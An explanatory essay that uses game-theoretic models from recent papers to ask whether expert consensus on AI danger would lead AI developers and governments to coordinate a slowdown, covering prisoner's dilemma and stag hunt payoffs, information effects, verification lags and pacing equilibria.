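# Does global consensus on AI safety lead developers and states to act together?

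## What is being claimed, and what would count as acting together?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a statement that society may need the option to slow the automation of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that no company or country could easily slow it alone, because each is under intense pressure from its competitors.

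Each side in a race to develop AI hurries because it fears that the other will get ahead. Many people who work on AI safety, that is, on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control, hope that agreement about the danger would let everyone who matters adopt the same restraint at once, so that nobody would lose by it. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further, calling coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

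### From belief to conduct

The hope bundles several claims together, and a person could accept some of them while rejecting others. In order, from what people believe to what they do, they are:

1. Experts agree that advanced AI is dangerous, and roughly how dangerous.
2. The executives and officials who decide what gets built come to share that view.
3. Each of these decision-makers knows that the others share it, and knows that the others know this too.
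4. They settle on a rule that lays down who must refrain from what, and until when.
5. Outsiders can check whether each party keeps the rule.
6. The parties behave differently from how they would have behaved without it.

The early steps can succeed and the later ones still fail. If each step had an 80% chance of success once all the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would have only about a 26% chance. The steps also call for different kinds of evidence. Surveys can show whether experts agree. Game theory and experiments address whether people who agree will also trust one another, and only the record of companies and states can show whether they keep their word. Each question below tests one or more of these steps.

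Joint restraint could also come about without consensus. A government might force companies to slow down even if their executives had never agreed with anyone about AI safety. The claim that consensus leads to coordination would still be wrong if the early steps didn't help bring about the last one.

### Consensus, common knowledge, coordination, lockstep

Consensus means wide agreement among the relevant people, so a claim of consensus is vague until it specifies who agrees and on what. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found no global consensus even on what AI safety is. China, for example, defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments did. Yet China had taken part in both AI safety summits held by then, and scientists from 30 countries had contributed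 to a shared report on the risks. So states can do some things together without a common definition of AI safety.

People can also agree that a danger exists without agreeing on what to do about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among the July signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He has also argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian ones do (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The two positions are compatible, because someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may want everyone to slow down and also conclude that, if they don't, the more careful side should build AGI first.

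Common knowledge is a stronger condition than shared belief. Suppose that every student in a class knows the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example and calls the students' situation mutual knowledge. Then one student mentions the delay aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the delay common knowledge.

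AI executives who privately worry about the race could be in the position of the silent students. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of names can do that. The signatures showed publicly that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but they did not show that any particular company would slow down if its rivals did. A rival would want to know that when deciding whether to slow down itself.

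Coordination means that each party acts as it does because it expects the others to do their part. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a place to meet. Each has reason to go to a given floor only if the other is likely to go there, and the other is likely to go there only if they expect the first to do so. Each therefore needs a well-founded expectation about what the other expects. Real people may never have endless layers of knowledge about what others know, so researchers have also worked out weaker notions, such as common belief. For AI developers, the practical question is how confident each is that the others will do their part.

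This definition excludes much that might pass for acting together. If every developer slows down because chips are scarce, they are acting in parallel without coordinating. If one developer holds back a model regardless of what its rivals do, it is acting alone. A joint declaration is evidence about the parties' beliefs and perhaps their intentions. It becomes coordination when a party gives up something it would otherwise have done, and does so because the others are giving it up too.

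Lockstep is the most demanding form of acting together, in which all the leading parties adopt the same restraint at the same time so that none falls behind. Experts cited by Nolan say the companies want something close to this, with neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Developers can also cooperate more loosely, by working together on safety techniques or ways to prevent misuse while still competing for speed. These looser arrangements usually require them to give up less, so success with them is weak evidence that developers could manage lockstep.

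### Who would have to act

The five groups that matter most are the frontier developers in the United States, those in China, the US government, the Chinese government, and the remaining states. Their interests differ even where their beliefs coincide. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as seeking national advantage, and "middle powers" such as the United Kingdom as most worried about losing access to the technology. Many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for infrastructure and computing power. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI.

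People disagree about how many of these parties must take part. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi collected comments from people who had signed the letter in July. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought a mechanism need not start out global, because the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with" and their commitment would sway other countries. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make it harder to say how many parties are needed. Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that once capable models of this kind circulate, no single company or government controls who has the capability.

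### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help examine whether agreement would be enough for developers to act together. Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Each can either restrain itself or race, that is, develop AI as fast as possible for fear that the other will get ahead. In the table, a higher number means an outcome the developer prefers, and A's number comes first.

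| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its choice alone. Under mutual restraint, either side could go from 3 to 4 by racing.

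In this game, racing earns A one point more than restraint would, however confident A is about what B will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the two to reach the bad outcome. Public statements and common knowledge therefore don't change the result of a single round unless they change the payoffs.

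The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is each hunter's best choice if the other hunts it too, and the worst if the other goes after a hare. In the table, a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that the lone racer does worse than it would under joint restraint, rather than better.

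Suppose the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a developer that pulls ahead of a cautious rival still runs a serious risk of losing control of its own systems. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to every other outcome, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thought its rival had a 50% chance of restraining would race, even though it would prefer joint restraint, and its rival might race for the same reason. Game theorists also call this an assurance game, because the players lack assurance about each other.

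Assurance is harder to get when there are more players. If one polluter can spoil a lake, each user has to trust all the others. If A had five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and a single racer could spoil the arrangement, the chance that all five would hold back would be about 59%, low enough that A would race given the payoffs above.

Consensus could therefore help in two ways. Agreement about how dangerous a race is might persuade each side that winning alone is worth less than it had thought, changing the payoffs from those of a prisoner's dilemma to those of a stag hunt. Common knowledge of that agreement might then make each side more confident that the other will cooperate, and so move them from the worse equilibrium to the better one. This second effect is possible only once the payoffs have changed, whether through consensus or something else.

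News coverage tends to skip this distinction. In July, Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. But both are also true of a stag hunt. The games differ in whether a company would still want to race if it were certain that the others had stopped, and we can't learn that from its signature on a statement. The answer may also vary with the kind of cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into situations of this kind, classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It treats standard-setting as a pure coordination problem, or as one in which all sides want a common standard but each would prefer its own.

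A party may also see no dilemma at all. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two racers earn 2 points each and two cautious players earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, where both sides race and are content to do so. The dilemma appears only after one counts the risk that racers build up over many rounds. Two players who are always cautious can expect 59 points in total, and two who always race can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint caution scores higher once the chance of disaster passes about 13%. A government that puts the danger below such a threshold has no coordination problem to solve. It disagrees with safety advocates about the facts, so assurances about its rivals would not change its mind.

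### Where the two sides start

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the hopeful view. They argue that racing to AGI is too risky to be in even the likely winner's interest, so if the leading nations come to understand the risks, cooperation and international regulation are "far from unrealistic". They start from a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above, except that a side that restrains itself alone gets 0 instead of 1, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. They then revise the payoffs until the game is a stag hunt. They also want verification, so that each side can see whether the other complies, and enforcement, to make cheating less worthwhile. They do not estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is.

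Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that international AI governance has failed because of political economy (the distribution of money and power among the parties and what each stands to gain), not a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate its own industry whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to do so by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its confidential model weights (the trained parameters of its systems) to outsiders. Companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure and limits on capability. On this account, better-designed summits will not help much, and rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging.

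The two positions are closer than they first appear. Wilkinson and colleagues also hold that international agreements require shared basic assessments of risk, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their whole case on self-interest. They disagree about whether understanding the danger better would change what governments and companies see as their interests. If officials in Washington and Beijing race because they have not considered the risk of catastrophe, persuading them of it could change their behavior a great deal. If they have already considered it and still prefer to race, further agreement among scientists will probably change little.

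## How dangerous must a race look before rivals prefer restraint?

Governments that have weighed the danger of a race and still want to race may think the danger is small. A change to the prisoner's dilemma above shows how large the danger would have to look before they preferred restraint.

Let *q* be the chance that everyone survives if anyone races, and let a catastrophe be worth 0 to both sides. A developer that expected 4 points from racing while its rival held back now expects 4*q*. The other payoffs are also multiplied by *q*, except for the 3 that each side gets when nobody races.

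| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | *q*, 4*q* |
| A races | 4*q*, *q* | 2*q*, 2*q* |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4*q* by racing, where *q* is A's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Holding back is then A's best reply if A puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% or more (*q* ≤ 0.75). If B races, A gets *q* by holding back and 2*q* by racing, so A prefers to race unless catastrophe is certain. Fear of catastrophe can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but both sides racing remains an equilibrium.

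A also needs some confidence that B will hold back. If A thinks B will do so with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) from restraint and 4*qp* + 2*q*(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint has the higher average payoff when *p* is above *q* / (3(1 − *q*)).

| Chance of catastrophe, as A sees it | *q* | Confidence A needs in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | no confidence is enough |
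| 25% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 11% |

The more dangerous the race looks, the less the two sides need to trust each other. Some trust is still needed at a 50% or 75% risk, but this depends on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. If each racer instead brought its own independent risk, everyone would survive a two-sided race with probability *q*². The expected payoff from racing against a racer would then be 2*q*², compared with *q* from holding back. Racing would be worse whenever *q* was below 0.5, so each side would hold back whatever it expected of the other.

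The 25% threshold comes from the stakes in the table, not from an estimate about AI. In the table, a lone racer gains 1 point over joint restraint if all goes well and loses 3 if it doesn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a general rule. If winning is better than joint restraint by *W* and catastrophe is worse than it by *D*, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes *W* / (*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if it is 99 times *W*. Two officials who agree on the odds of disaster can therefore disagree about racing because they weigh the stakes differently. The post treats nine as a conservative ratio, since catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. One reader objected that a leader might see superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities,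 as a personal chance to escape death from old age, which would make *W* enormous and raise the threshold.

The 25% threshold doesn't depend on the payoff of the side left behind, though people who favor racing often stress how terrible it would be if the rival won. The LessWrong post makes the same point about its own model. That payoff does affect how confident each side must be that the other will show restraint. If being left behind is worth 0 instead of *q*, A must be 88% sure of B's restraint at *q* = 0.7, up from 78%. The game is still a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but fear of losing can keep both sides in a race they would rather leave.

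### When one side worries less

A and B may instead disagree about the danger. If A believes that *q* is 0.7 and B believes it is 0.9, B expects 3.6 from racing against a restrained rival and only 3 from joint restraint. Against a rival that races, B expects 1.8 from racing and 0.9 from holding back. B therefore races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because it expects 1.4 from racing against B and 0.7 from holding back. Both end up in a race, although each would prefer joint restraint.

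Openness about beliefs helps rivals agree on restraint when both are worried enough, but it harms the deal when only one is, because it exposes the other's lack of concern. If A wrongly believed that B shared its fears, A might hold back, but it has no reason to once it learns what B really thinks.

Average opinion is a poor guide for the same reason. If A's figure is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, B still races, even though two parties who both believed the average, 0.7, could sustain joint restraint. Restraint depends on the least worried party whose participation is necessary, so a survey that found high average concern among experts would not show that restraint will hold. B gains only 0.6 points by breaking the deal, so a larger expected penalty would keep it in without changing its beliefs. Cutting the prize for winning alone from 4 points to below 3.33 would also work.

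Published models mostly leave out the possibility that rivals perceive the danger differently. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived costs of hurrying exceed the advantage of being first, but they assume that both countries perceive the same costs and benefits. In practice, both sides may see too little danger to prefer restraint. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

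### Knowing how strong the rival is

Learning about each other's progress can also make a race between rivals more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

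Restraint in this model means choosing full safety, and the condition for it depends on what the teams know. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose full safety if μ is at least the enmity times the number of teams. Skill then matters so much more than haste that cutting corners gains little. If every team knows every capability, the leader is fully safe only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, it accepts a 60% chance of disaster. For an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

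| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. This happens more often, so public information tends to make disaster more likely. But private information can be more dangerous in some cases. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

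Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In the plotted high-enmity example, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above roughly 6, and safer when it is below. When information is public, rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, and rivals who learn that they are close hurry. The second effect dominates only when small leads decide the race. As decisiveness approaches zero, both states choose full safety.

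Two Cold War cases illustrate how information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close rival and sped up the American satellite program. These cases were chosen to show how the model works, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

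An agreement to disclose more about AI projects could therefore encourage restraint or weaken it. It would help each side see whether the other was holding back, but it might also reveal that the two were nearly level. Neither model can show whether fear of extinction would stop a race altogether, because in both the worst outcome is worth at most 1 point less than a safe victory.

### Pausing or racing

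*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that ceiling. Two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or to race. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, while a state that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1, and losing the race is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both lose *C*, which can be far larger than 1.

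Suppose that two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause once *C* reaches about 1.6, and the best reply to either choice once *C* reaches about 8.9. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. If the loser's payoff is 0.3 instead of 0, winning matters less and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if the states are less certain that superintelligence is possible, because racing then gives a less reliable advantage.

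When one state starts ahead, the state behind has more reason to break a joint pause. Suppose *C* is 2, which is enough for a stable joint pause between equals, but one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader now prefers to pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and fears losing control. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking a careful leader, and it would join the pause only if *C* were about 3.6 or higher. A leading government could therefore be right to suspect that its rival would not match its restraint, even if both feared losing control equally.

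Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and safety summits. These signs of concern don't show whether any government's *C* is above 1.6. The model also gives both states the same *C*, with differing beliefs left to future work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who take the hopeful view described earlier, use no formula. They turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps:

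1. They lower joint racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely.
2. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centers or catch up.
3. They raise joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own and carries less risk of military escalation.

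The first step leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone still has a payoff of 4 and joint restraint 3. The second step makes the two payoffs equal, and only the third makes restraint strictly the best reply to restraint. In these tables, then, the stag hunt comes from doubts about the prize and hopes for cooperation, not from the danger of a two-sided race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have relied more on danger, because they also argue that racing endangers the winner, which is a reason to lower the payoff for racing alone in the first step. Katzke and Futerman (2025) take that route in *The Manhattan Trap* and conclude from the dangers that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the tables can't be used to work out how much confidence each side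 would need.

### Faster detection in place of greater fear

Even a party that prefers restraint to an open race may hope to cheat and get ahead before anyone notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two powers that already have an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth *U*, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If one side secretly defects, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race follows. Let *d* be the chance that this race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is worth *U* × (1 − *d*) × *w*, and the agreement is stable while that product is below 1.

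The paper suggests 1.5 for *U* and 10% for *d*. If detection is slow and the first defector has a 90% chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, and the agreement fails. The agreement could survive if both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 26% instead of 10%, or if faster detection cut the defector's chance of winning from 90% to 74%. Either change would lower the value of defecting to about 1.

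With instant detection the defector would have no head start, and its chance of winning would be about 50%. Defecting would then be worth at most 0.75, even to a government that saw no danger at all. Checking could thus make up for a lack of consensus. A party like B, which is too relaxed about the risks to keep a deal on trust, might keep one if it expected its rival to catch it quickly. Fear could also do the whole job alone. Once *d* passes a third, defecting doesn't pay even for a side that is sure to win. (The report prints this threshold as 1/*U*, which would be two-thirds, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*.)

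The leader is harder to persuade. With an 80% chance of winning an open race, it would value that race at 1.08 and stay out. It would join if it put the danger at about 17% or more, or if the other side offered enough concessions. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and valuing defeat above 0 makes defection more tempting than they calculate. The agreement's success then depends on how quickly inspectors, or chips that report how their owners use them, could expose a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that a pause is sustainable only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating.

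### The argument that everyone will accelerate

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development may have only one equilibrium, in which everyone accelerates even though all would prefer that everyone held back. The theorem, which Dasdan verified with the proof checker Lean, requires that each actor do better by accelerating whatever the others do, and that all prefer joint restraint to joint acceleration. In the table with *q*, both conditions hold when *q* is above 0.75. Below that value, accelerating is no longer better against a restrained rival, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

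Dasdan defends the condition on acceleration by pointing out that an actor that races while others wait could capture the whole market, and that one that waits while others race could be eliminated. This defense includes the prize for racing alone but omits the danger. Dasdan considers the danger only when defending the other condition, arguing that a catastrophe would strike the winner too and could make victory worth less than nothing. If it did, racing alone would be worse than joint restraint, so accelerating would no longer be the best choice in every case. Dasdan largely accepts this in the November 2026 revision, calling the condition on acceleration plausible but not claiming to establish it, and says that the problem is one of assurance if no actor gains by abandoning joint restraint alone.

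Mutual racing could still be the only equilibrium if even one important party discounts the danger. Dasdan gives a two-player example in which this happens even though only one side always does better by racing. A and B, with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9, are such a pair.

Actors might also race despite preferring joint restraint if each adds only a little to the total risk. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to the danger and would have a 50% chance of surviving if they all raced. If only one raced, the chance of survival would be 93%. With the payoffs used above, that developer would expect 3.7 points from racing alone, against 3 from joint restraint, so it would break a pact that all ten preferred to a general race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect between two states, which take less care when the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The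 argument is strong for the universities, open-source communities and companies merely deploying AI that Dasdan includes among the actors, but weaker for a frontier developer so close to superintelligence that its own project creates most of the danger.

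## Can rivals slow down together with no government to enforce it?

Most of the models above treat restraint as a one-time choice. Real developers can change speed from month to month and react to a rival's changes, so the prospect of a rival's reaction might restrain them even without a government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when that prospect is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit.

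Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which raises the safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle safely. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain above it until it rises to their level.

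In this model, a firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Here α is how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm holds back only because of the danger or its rival's reaction.

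The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 59%. In the model, the hazard may rise as the firms move further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

### Three levels of danger

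Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability stays exactly on the threshold. If a firm starts on the threshold and the hazard is constant at 0.9, the table shows what happens to its profits over one unit of time. In the last row, the leader is far enough ahead to keep its lead throughout.

| What the firms do | Profits without a disaster (start = 1) | Chance of no disaster | Average profits |
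|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 1.65 | 100% | 1.65 |
| Both race | 2.72 | 41% | 1.11 |
| Leader paces, follower races | 1.00 (leader) | 100% | 1.00 |

Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5 with these numbers. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk. Two level firms then can't keep pacing forever in any equilibrium, because either could guarantee itself more by racing.

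A leader that slows down alone loses more, because it gives up its own growth while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The loss is (1 − *g*)α, or 1.0. Between 0.5 and 1.0, therefore, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

Here a leader can have good reason to slow first, unlike a developer facing a racer in the single-round table with *q*. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a leader that slows makes everyone safe for as long as it stays ahead.

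The two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, so stronger rivalry (a higher β) widens the range in which firms need assurance about each other. It also makes joint pacing more attractive, because firms that mostly take profits from each other lose little by slowing down together. If β were 1.9 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.8 they would be 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out universal racing. But if the risk starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold, universal racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as a racing firm.

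### Why a leader would wait

In the pacing strategy, two firms that are tied race while they are below the threshold, advance along it once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, because its progress adds no danger until it takes the lead and going slowly would make the leader less willing to wait. The leader must either race into danger to keep its lead or let the follower catch up, so that both can pace from then on.

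In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to 0.5, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's prospects, measured as discounted future profits per unit of current profit, are then:

- 0.3448 if it races at once;
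- 0.3396 if it slows but the rival keeps racing after drawing level;
- about 0.370, by the paper's formulas, if it slows and the rival then paces too.

Slowing therefore benefits the leader only if its rival slows too. But the leader loses little if the rival keeps racing, because it can resume racing as soon as the rival passes the threshold. On these figures, the leader would need to be only about 17% confident that its rival would do the same to try slowing.

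Pacing becomes harder if one firm is far ahead or safety research is far behind. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader on the threshold would wait only if its lead were below about 0.29. Two equally advanced firms would pause only if they were no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Further above it, they would race forever despite knowing the danger, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety research and would remain exposed in the meantime. Such an arrangement would therefore have to begin early.

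The firms can also explicitly threaten that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a much wider class of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat can then sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing. It is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In the base model, firms are never mistaken about what a rival is doing, but in practice one false report of cheating could start a race that the strategy has no way to end.

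### What agreement can change

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms are in a stag hunt. They agree about the danger and would both rather slow down, but they may still race if each expects the other to. A joint announcement could change those expectations, and nobody would have to enforce the agreement, because neither firm would gain by breaking it. This supports the hopeful view that consensus can lead rivals to act together, at least when the danger is in the middle range.

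At a hazard of 0.4, racing together is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing together is worth 0.400. A declaration would change nothing, because the firms already prefer the race. The public might not prefer it, since these firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the harm to society into account.

Firms that trust each other may not choose the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is in the middle range and the firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, and both firms get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. Coordination between companies could therefore leave more danger than the public would accept.

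### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released. In another version of the model, a new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag *L*. A cheating firm can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lasting lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L\**. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the formulas give:

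| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | any |

If the hazard is 0.9 and the lag is 0.61, then by the time the rival's faster models reach the market, a cheater earns about 84% more than it would have by pacing. The units are abstract, so converting 0.61 to months requires estimates of real growth and discount rates.

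If rival firms could never see each other's work, they would pace themselves only at a hazard of at least 1.0. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both would prefer joint pacing but each would gain by cheating, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they can watch and respond to each other, the game becomes a stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* finds a similar gap in its game. Joint caution becomes worthwhile at a 13% chance of disaster, but players who cannot react to each other can sustain it only above about 51.5%.

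Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, and they give the research organization METR as an example. Transparency makes pacing possible but not certain, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. This version uses a looser standard of equilibrium, which does not require that a firm would still want to race if its rival unexpectedly slowed. The model assumes that hidden systems are harmless until release. If they could cause a disaster earlier, a cheater would run that risk before earning anything from the system, so the model probably overstates the temptation to cheat.

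The tolerable lag may also shrink over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that pause while their computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but two years later it would need less than six. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

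### Doubts about the rival

Trust matters more when a firm cannot undo its restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop development but can never restart it. The danger ends when both have stopped, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Each also fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops.

In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever about 1.2. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas divide trust into three ranges:

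- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, willing firms may stop immediately or race forever.
- Above 17%, permanent racing becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, the chance that two willing firms both race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is close to suicidal in the example. With less at stake, firms would need more trust.

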